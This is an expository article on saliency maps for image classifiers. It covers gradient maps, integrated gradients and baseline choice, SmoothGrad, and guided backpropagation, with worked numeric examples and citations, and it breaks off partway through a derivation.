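# The limits of saliency maps for image classifiers: why pixel importance in one image does not transfer to others

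## Image classifiers and what a saliency map claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a number to each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "automobile" or "soup bowl". The class with the highest number is its answer. Neural networks became the standard method for this task after 2012, when one called AlexNet easily won the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition over 1,000 classes. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically. Reading them gives almost no idea why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat.

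A saliency map is one of the oldest ways to investigate how an image classifier reaches its answer. It is an array the size of the picture that gives each pixel an importance for one class, usually displayed as a heatmap over the picture. The map describes one classification of one picture, but the people who look at it mostly want to know whether the classifier recognises cats, for example, by sensible features and will continue to do so. Researchers have long disputed how far the map supports that broader conclusion, and understanding the dispute requires some knowledge of how a classifier gets from pixels to an answer.

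### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, and each one means little by itself. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) gives this as one reason why networks need explaining after training, and the other is that their computation is long and hard to follow. A model that adds up age, weight and heart rate with a few coefficients has neither problem.

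Most work on saliency maps concerns convolutional networks, which process the pixel grid in layers. Their basic part is the filter, a small block of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the sum is 3 over a patch that goes from black on the left to white on the right, 0 over even grey, and −3 over the mirror image of the first patch. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the darker side on the left. Real networks learn their filters during training, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) notes that those in the first layer often become edge and blob detectors whatever the training task.

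A channel, or feature map, is the grid of responses that one filter gives across the image. A layer has many filters, so it produces many channels. Each filter in the next layer takes input from all of them, which lets later layers combine edges into corners, textures and parts of objects. Because the same filter slides across the whole image, shifting the photograph by two pixels also shifts the pattern in the channel by two pixels.

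The network then applies the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the example above, 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. Without the ReLU or something like it, extra layers would be pointless. Birchfield shows that two purely linear layers amount to a single linear layer, because one can multiply their weights together in advance. Any number of such layers would still produce one weighted sum of the pixels. With ReLUs in between, a pixel's effect depends on which units are on, and that depends on the rest of the image.

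Pooling then shrinks the channels, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width. Designers usually double the number of channels in the following layer to compensate. After several rounds, the network has a coarse grid with many channels. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the remaining values for each class, and this sum is the class score, or logit.

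A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for automobile become 84%, 11% and 4%. If the dog score now drops to 0, the probability of cat rises to 91%, although the cat score has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred to work with scores for this reason. They wanted to generate images typical of one class, and an image can raise a class's probability merely by suppressing its rivals.

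### One map for one network, one image and one class

Many saliency maps start from a gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. If the gradient of the cat score with respect to the red value of one pixel is 0.5, raising the red value by 0.01 raises the cat score by about 0.005. This figure is approximate because the gradient is the slope at this image, and the slope may be different a short distance away. If the gradient were negative, raising the red value slightly would lower the score.

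A saliency map depends on the network, the image and the class. According to *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, a method takes an image with $p$ inputs and a class $c$ and returns a relevance value for each input, $[R_1^c, \ldots, R_p^c]$. Some methods compute these values, called attributions, from gradients, while others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Retraining the network, using a different photograph or choosing the class "dog" instead of "cat" can each change the whole map.

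The choice of method can also change the map, even for the same network, image and class. In an example from the same chapter, a network with 1,000 classes labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two maps built from pixel gradients highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which uses the channels of a late layer, highlighted only the book.

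A statement about one prediction on one image is a local explanation. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) defines it as a rule that predicts the response of the classifier $f$ in a neighbourhood of one image $x_0$. The gradient supplies such a rule:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \langle \nabla f(x_0),\, x - x_0 \rangle$$

The formula starts with the output at $x_0$ and adds each pixel's change multiplied by that pixel's gradient. A global claim, by contrast, describes how the classifier behaves over many images, for example "this network recognises cats by their ears".

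If a classifier is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. This is the only case in which a single gradient map fully describes the classifier's response to every image, up to a constant. The 2017 paper reasonably treats the unchanging map as a defect, because it cannot show what is salient in a particular picture. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts linear models, which describe global relationships, with deep networks, where moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

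### Where the maps came from

Researchers used gradients to explain single predictions before deep networks made the method popular. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, argued that existing tools ranked inputs by their usefulness over a whole dataset and could not explain individual predictions. They proposed the "local explanation vector", the gradient of the predicted class probability at one data point. On 16 by 16 pixel images of handwritten digits, the vector for a "two" showed roughly which strokes to add or erase to turn it into an "eight".

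The chemical example from Baehrens and colleagues is more instructive about transfer. They trained a model to predict whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures, and ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to make compounds mutagenic came out near the top, and the five known to counteract them were near the bottom. Yet epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them, which matches an established finding that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. The overall trend therefore did not hold for steroids, and anyone who generalised from one steroid's explanation would have been wrong about most other compounds with an epoxide.

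The averaging made sense because each input was a count of the same substructure in every compound, whereas a pixel at a given position can show different things in different photographs.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the approach to deep convolutional networks four years later. They trained their network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. They distinguished two kinds of picture. The first was an artificial image generated to maximise a class score, which is tied to the class rather than to any one photograph. The second was the saliency map, which they called "image-specific".

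"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" predicted that large gradients would fall on the object. It used saliency maps, with an added step that grouped pixels by colour, to produce bounding boxes for an object localisation contest. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained with location labels. This was a respectable result for a network trained without them, and it suggests that the maps often fall on or near the object. However, a localisation score does not show whether the network used those pixels in the way the map implies.

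### Three questions and three senses of transfer

People who look at a map may want to know any of the following:

- Which pixels matter to this score on this image?
- Does the map reflect what the network learned in training?
- What does the map imply about other images?

Researchers can test the importance of pixels directly by covering some of them and running the network again. The result depends on what they cover the pixels with, and Bau points out that a grey square is as arbitrary as a blur. It is harder to judge by eye whether a map reflects what the network has learned. Because objects have outlines, even an untrained edge filter produces a plausible drawing of a cat, so researchers have compared maps before and after replacing a network's weights with random values. *Saliency Maps* explains that the underlying difficulty is the lack of a ground truth for what the explanation of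 an ordinary photograph should be.

Even a map that is right on both counts may imply nothing about other images. Bau lists this among the drawbacks of covering experiments, which analyse one image at a time. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports a common objection that hoping to understand a complex model from a single such explanation is "perhaps too optimistic, if not naive".

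The strength of the objection depends on what one hopes will transfer to other images. For example, a photograph might show a cat with its ears in the upper left of the frame, and the saliency map might be bright over the ears.

Transfer by position would mean that pixels in the same positions matter in other photographs. A cat at the upper left of one photograph may be at the lower right of the next, with a curtain at the upper left. Probably nobody would defend this kind of transfer for ordinary photographs, and it is implausible because the classifier slides the same filters across the whole image.

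If importance transferred by kind of content, ears would matter in other cat photographs, wherever they appear in the frame. People usually mean this when they conclude that a network "looks at the ears". It could be true, but one map is weak evidence for it. For example, when a cat is seen from behind, the network may reach the same score from the fur and the tail.

In the most demanding sense, a saliency map lets someone predict the classifier's behaviour. For example, a person who sees the ears highlighted in a cat photograph might predict that the network will stop answering "cat" when a hat covers them. This prediction can fail even if ears contribute to the score in every cat photograph, because the cat's other visible features may be enough to produce the same answer.

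An experiment by Birchfield separates some of these senses. He trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, then trained another on the same photographs after adding a white 5 by 5 pixel marker to the top-left corner of every automobile. The second network was right on 98.0% of test images with the marker and 63.0% without it, while the first scored 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it. On marked images, the brightest point of the second network's gradient map fell inside the marker's square 96% of the time, and the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map always did. Transfer by position holds here because the marker is always in the same place, which is unusual for a cue.

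On clean images, the Grad-CAM peak still fell in the now empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. Birchfield sees this as a point in favour of using Grad-CAM to detect shortcuts. That seems fair for someone who already knows about the marker, but anyone else would see a bright patch over an unremarkable corner, with little to explain it. The most important fact about the network's behaviour, the fall from 98.0% to 63.0%, came from running it on clean images and not from any map.

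### Present use in pathology

Heatmaps remain common in medical research. In computational pathology, software classifies tissue scans, usually after cutting them into tiles because the scans are so large. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed more than 100 studies and found that researchers have used explanation methods mainly for visualisation. A heatmap can reveal that a model responds to pen marks, folded tissue or traces of a particular scanner rather than the tumour. Plain gradient maps are common in research on small patches of tissue, but the review describes them as too unstable to use alone for quality assurance or clinical reporting, because slight changes in colour or staining can alter them.

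Innani and colleagues classify most explanation methods in the field as local. They consider heatmaps useful for exploration and debugging but insufficient for clinical deployment, because a heatmap cannot show whether a prediction rests on a spurious correlation or sound reasoning. They also report that different methods routinely highlight different regions of the same slide. They recommend publishing at least one gradient-based map and one made by altering the image, and describing where the maps differ.

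*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that studies the inside of neural networks, lists saliency methods separately from "mechanistic" ones, which examine a network's internal representations and computations. The distinction also has practical importance in pathology. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on cancer slides, discusses attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each tile when it combines them into one prediction. These maps mainly show where the evidence is concentrated, not which tissue features drive the decision. When the relevant features extend across large regions or the whole slide, pointing to a location often explains very little.

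## Gradient maps and three ways of correcting them

Plain gradient maps are often speckled, and they can be blank where a pixel clearly matters. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are meant to correct these faults by multiplying, summing and averaging the gradient, respectively. They work to some extent, but each depends on a choice that has little to do with the network and can change the map considerably.

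### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues compute the map in five steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network, keeping a record of which ReLUs are on and which value won in each pooling block.
2. Choose a class, usually the one with the highest score, and take its score before softmax.
3. Work backwards from this score to the pixels, one layer at a time. A ReLU that was on passes the gradient through unchanged, and one that was off passes zero. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value.
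4. Take the absolute value of the gradient for every colour value of every pixel.
5. Keep the largest of the three colour results as the pixel's importance.

In symbols, the importance of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ for class $c$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A gradient map is fast to compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas covering each part of an image in turn takes hundreds of forward passes.

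A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This is a contrast detector whose score is the absolute difference in brightness between the two pixels. Image A has the values (0.9, 0.1), so the first ReLU receives 0.8 and is on, while the second receives −0.8 and is off. The score is 0.8. Only the first ReLU passes a gradient back, so the gradient of the score is (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel raises the score, and brightening the second lowers it at the same rate. If the second pixel were brighter, the second ReLU would be on instead and both signs would flip. For image A, the map after step 4 is (1, 1).

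Simonyan and colleagues justify the map by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a weight determines how much a pixel can matter. They also read it as showing the pixels that need to change the least to affect the score the most. This describes the score's sensitivity to each pixel, which is easy to mistake for how much the pixel contributed to the score. The gradient of (1, −1) does not show that the first pixel is bright and the second nearly black.

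### Gradient times input

People who debug linear models usually look at each coefficient multiplied by the value of its input, since these products add up to the output (apart from a constant). Gradient times input does the same for a network:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

On image A this gives (0.9 × 1, 0.1 × −1) = (0.9, −0.1), which adds up to the score of 0.8. The bright pixel now gets most of the credit.

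The attributions add up to the score because the two-pixel network has no biases, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the score and the attribution are both 0. At $x = 10.1$, the score is 0.1, but gradient times input jumps to 10.1. The two differ by the bias of −10, which the map omits because it shows only pixels.

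Multiplying the gradient by the input also copies features of the photograph into the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that the product tends to look sharper than the gradient, but that the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. An edge between black and white can appear on the map even if the gradient has no edge there. Worse, a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 stands for black and the network recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball. The colour that disappears depends on how the programmer encoded the pixels. If the values run from −1 to 1, it is mid-grey.

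### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can also vanish because a network has already seen enough. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with one input and one ReLU:

$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the ReLU receives −1 and is off, so the gradient is 0. The plain map would therefore mark the only input as irrelevant, although the score would be 0 without it. Multiplying the gradient by the input leaves the problem in place, as Shrikumar and colleagues say, because the product is 2 × 0 = 0. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write instead that gradient times input can address saturation.

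Saturation is common in real classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), part of the work that led to *Axiomatic Attribution*, dimmed photographs and recorded the output of an Inception network, a large convolutional classifier, at each brightness. For most images, the output had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. The class scores before softmax flattened too, so softmax's squashing of large scores does not fully explain the effect.

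Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients on the way up as well as at the end. It starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of evidence, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is 0 the network receives the baseline, and when it is 1 it receives the real image. With a black baseline, the images in between are darkened copies of the real image. The integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the real image, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value between the two.

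In the saturated example, the input moves from the baseline of 0 to its value of 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the score.

On image A with a black baseline, the first pixel is brighter than the second at every point on the path after the start. The gradient therefore stays at (1, −1), and the attributions are (0.9, −0.1), which gradient times input also gives. The two methods differ only when the gradient changes along the path or the baseline is not zero.

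A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. In the saturated example, five equal steps are at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at only the first two, which gives an attribution of 0.8. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, so a map takes that many backward passes instead of one.

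### What completeness guarantees

It is no accident that the attributions in both examples add up to the change in the score. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

To see why it holds, treat the score along the path as a function of $\alpha$ alone. As $\alpha$ increases, every pixel moves at the speed $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the score changes at the rate

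$$\frac{dS_c}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding up this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in the score. Doing the same for one pixel's term in the sum gives that pixel's attribution. Bau describes the method as a line integral split up by pixel. Completeness also provides a check, because if the attributions do not add up to roughly this total change, the computation needs more steps.

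The linear model $S = w \cdot x$ is the easiest case. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the average along any path is also $w$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i$$

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the image, gives $w$ again. Adebayo and colleagues, in the October 2018 version of their paper, print half the correct value for integrated gradients, $(x - x') \odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Their integral contains $w\alpha$ where it should contain $w$, probably because they differentiated with respect to the final image instead of the intermediate one. The printed formula violates completeness. If $w = (2, 1)$, $x = (0.9, 0.1)$ and the baseline is black, the score is 1.9. The correct attributions, 1.8 and 0.1, add up to 1.9, but the printed formula gives 0.9 and 0.05, which add up to 0.95. Halving every attribution does not change the order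 of the pixels or the look of a rescaled map, so the paper's broader argument still holds.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but barely constrains how that sum is divided among the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one prediction to explain and as many unknowns as inputs, so infinitely many attributions fit. Other axioms narrow the choice. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

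Even so, sensible methods can disagree. For $S = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to the first input, because the smaller value limits the result. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives 0.5 to each input. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

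### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and for object recognition they choose a black image. These requirements leave a lot of freedom. In the two-pixel network, any image with two equal pixels has a score of exactly 0, and the difference between the pixels keeps the same sign all the way to image A. The gradient is thus (1, −1) along each path, but the attributions vary widely:

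| Baseline | Pixel 1 (value 0.9) | Pixel 2 (value 0.1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Dark grey (0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| White (1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With a black baseline, the first pixel gets all the credit, with a white baseline the second does, and with a mid-grey baseline they share it equally. The network and the image are the same each time, and all four attributions are complete. They explain different comparisons, such as why the score is higher than for a black image or why it is higher than for a white one, and a heatmap seldom makes clear which comparison it explains.

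The dark grey row shows another problem. The second pixel has the same value as the baseline, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 and the attribution is 0 whatever the gradients are. Yet brightening that pixel to 0.9 would reduce the score to 0. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, confirm that this zero attribution is a mathematical property of the method. In MNIST images of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of a typical image is black, so with a black baseline most of the map is 0 whatever the network computes.

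*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts get no importance when the baseline is black. According to the article, this is partly justified, since a method should not highlight things that are missing. But black pixels can represent missing information in one photograph and part of a whale in another. Similarly, if a model has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, a baseline of 0 would give no importance to a patient's blood sugar of 0, even though that level would be fatal.

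Several other baselines avoid a single fixed colour:

- A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its broad colours. In a smooth area, however, blurring hardly changes the pixels, so they again get almost no importance.
- Random noise hides no particular colour, but some pixels will match it by chance. Averaging over many noise images largely removes these gaps, at the cost of more computation.
- Other photographs from the training data are at least realistic. The images halfway between two photographs are not.

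*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that black, blurred or noisy baselines are not plausible medical scans, so the path from the baseline to the real scan passes through images unlike those the model was trained on. There may also be no difference between the scan and the baseline where the disease is. The paper recommends using realistic scans, altered to show little evidence of the disease, as baselines.

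The choice of baseline affects the score of integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with a measure based on deleting and inserting pixels, where higher is better. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports a larger comparison with two classifiers and three collections of photographs. Straight lines from random noise did about as well as, or better than, some recent methods that use image generators to build a more natural path from baseline to image. Changing the path between fixed endpoints can only move credit from one pixel to another, whereas changing the baseline changes the difference in score that the map explains.

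Two of their measures, deletion and insertion, rank the pixels by attribution and track the class probability. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the probability fall quickly and gives a low value. Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly and gives a high value.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
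|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 |
| Plain gradient, with signs | 0.254 | 0.244 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Integrated gradients, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Integrated gradients, average of 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The standard version with a black baseline did worse than gradient times input on both measures. On insertion, it also did worse than the uncorrected gradient with absolute values, so its stronger theoretical basis evidently does not make up for a bad baseline.

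The tests may overstate the noise baseline's lead. They replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is usually much closer to mid-grey than to black. The noise was also centred on mid-grey, and the zero point for gradient times input was mid-grey because the pixel values ran from −1 to 1. Both methods may have gained from measuring importance against a colour similar to the replacement colour. This cannot fully explain the lead, because averaging 16 noise baselines also put the highest-scoring pixel on the object more often than a black baseline did (85% against 71%), and that measure involves no replacement colour.

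Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They ask researchers to report choices such as the baseline along with the heatmap. This seems like the minimum for integrated gradients, since a reader who doesn't know the baseline cannot tell what the attributions sum to.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph. The network still classified it correctly at every noise level, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply as the noise increased. A map computed from one exact image may therefore reflect accidental details of that image.

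For example, the score $S = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, yet its gradient, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. The average gradient over even a small range of $x$ is close to 1, which describes the score's behavior much better.

SmoothGrad takes such an average by adding random noise to the image $n$ times and computing a map each time:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

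Here $M_c$ is the original map and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking results when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They had no correct maps to compare against, so they judged the results by eye. Across 200 photographs, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

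SmoothGrad barely changes the gradient on image A. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the noise makes the second pixel brighter than the first in only about 0.2% of copies, so the average gradient is roughly (0.995, −0.995). SmoothGrad does not fix saturation either. In the earlier example, noise of this size would almost never bring $x$ from 2 to below 1, so the average gradient stays practically 0. Smilkov and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies.

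A smoothed map no longer describes the network at the image itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls SmoothGrad slightly less precise as a local attribution for this reason, and *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes a trade-off between stability and fidelity. How serious this is depends on where the speckle comes from. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information from the map.

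Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. At the extreme, half of a black pixel's noisy copies would be darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that such copies add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share as high as 12.6%. Clipping the copies to the valid range avoids impossible colours.

### From numbers to a picture

All four methods produce numbers, which then have to be turned into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that the choices about how to do this are "surprisingly nuanced" and greatly affect the impression a map makes.

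Saliency maps are often displayed without their signs. On image A, integrated gradients gives (0.9, −0.1) against a black baseline, and a display of absolute values would show the second pixel as weak evidence for the class when it counts slightly against it. Dropping the signs of plain gradients can be reasonable, however, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can produce opposite signs for the same shape. Smilkov and colleagues therefore preferred absolute values for ImageNet photographs, but found signs informative for MNIST, where the digits are always white. Researchers later disputed whether absolute values are also fair when comparing trained and randomised networks.

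The sign of an attribution can add useful information. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and showed positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The edges of lesions were positive and their interiors negative, which suggested to them that the network focuses on the boundary. If the map had shown only absolute values, a lesion might have looked uniformly important.

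A gradient map also has to combine each pixel's colour channels into one value. Suppose a pixel has gradients of 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which is 0.5. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums the channels, then takes the absolute value, which gives 0 and would leave this pixel blank.

A few extreme pixels can dominate the brightness scale and leave the rest of the map almost black. The usual remedy is to cap the values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives the top 500 or so the same full brightness, even if one of them has 50 times the attribution of another. Most programs then stretch each map to fill the available range, so attributions of 8 and 2 look the same as 0.08 and 0.02. Sundararajan and Taly note that this destroys information about magnitude. It also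 hides the total that completeness guarantees, so viewers cannot tell whether a map accounts for a large change in the score or almost none.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether saliency maps lined up with an object in a photograph. The maps were shown as heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks, and both the style and the range of values displayed affected the answers. People also accepted maps that spilled over the edge of an object more readily than maps that covered too little of it. The study used the coarse maps of Grad-CAM, where the outline is relatively easy to see. Display choices such as colour probably matter even more for speckled gradient maps.

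## Methods that change the backward pass or stop at a hidden layer

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all start from true gradients. DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation instead change the rule that carries a signal back through the network. Their maps look much cleaner, but a good deal of that clarity comes from the photograph itself and has little to do with the class. Grad-CAM mostly avoids this problem by stopping at a late layer, though its maps are less detailed as a result. Occlusion doesn't use a backward pass.

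### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had excited a given unit deep inside a network. Their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero and runs the layers in reverse. It repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

1. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum was in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call the recorded positions "switches".
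2. Apply a ReLU to the signal, which removes negative values.
3. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value over the patch it came from.

An ordinary gradient calculation also does the first and third steps, so the two methods differ mainly at the ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined them into guided backpropagation. If a unit received the value $y$ in the forward pass and the signal $R$ arrives at it on the way back, the three rules pass on

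$$R \cdot \mathbb{1}[y > 0], \qquad R \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0], \qquad R \cdot \mathbb{1}[y > 0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0]$$

for the gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation respectively. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Unit in the forward pass | Signal arriving | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
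| On | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Off | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the backward pass, a negative signal at a unit means that raising the unit's activation would lower the class score. Guided backpropagation sets these signals to zero at every ReLU, so its result is no longer the gradient of the class score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

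For the two-pixel contrast detector, whose score is $|x_1 - x_2|$, the gradient and guided backpropagation both give (1, −1) on image A, which has the values (0.9, 0.1). DeconvNet gives (0, 0) because it also passes the signal through the ReLU that was off, and the two contributions cancel. If the detector has a second class, "plain surface", with the score $-|x_1 - x_2|$, the gradient for that class is (−1, 1), which correctly indicates that the score would rise if the pixels became more alike. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) for this class because every signal it could send back is negative.

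DeconvNet does not use the activation pattern, the record of which ReLU units are on for an image, so the pattern it produces depends on the photograph only through the pooling switches. In a network without pooling, a given unit would produce the same pattern for every photograph, apart from its overall strength. Springenberg and colleagues built such a network, and DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked there because it also uses the activation pattern. Both methods return a value for each colour channel of each pixel, the same resolution as a gradient map.

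### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation maps often look like a pencil drawing of the main object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that even an untrained network can produce such a drawing. They analysed a three-layer network (the input, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a layer of class scores) with random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the network has enough filters, its guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image, while its plain gradient map is approximately random noise.

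The argument works patch by patch. Let $y_j$ be the pixels in patch $j$, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects this filter's response at this patch to the class score. The patch's contribution to the gradient map is

$$\sum_i v_{ij}\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\; w_i$$

and guided backpropagation replaces $v_{ij}$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{ij})$. Only filters that respond to the patch appear in the sum. Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that respond all lie on the patch's side, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points along the patch.

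For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions, 45 degrees apart. Three of them respond: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Their sum is (2.41, 0), which is 2.41 times the patch. The plain gradient first multiplies each filter by its output weight, which in a random network is negative as often as positive. With the weights −1, 1 and −1, the sum is (−1, 1.41), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights. Here that leaves only (0.71, 0.71), but with hundreds of filters, the remaining ones are spread evenly around the patch's direction, so their average points in that direction.

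In the general case, if the weights have standard deviation $c$, the average contribution per filter is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\bigr]\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y_j > 0]\, w\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

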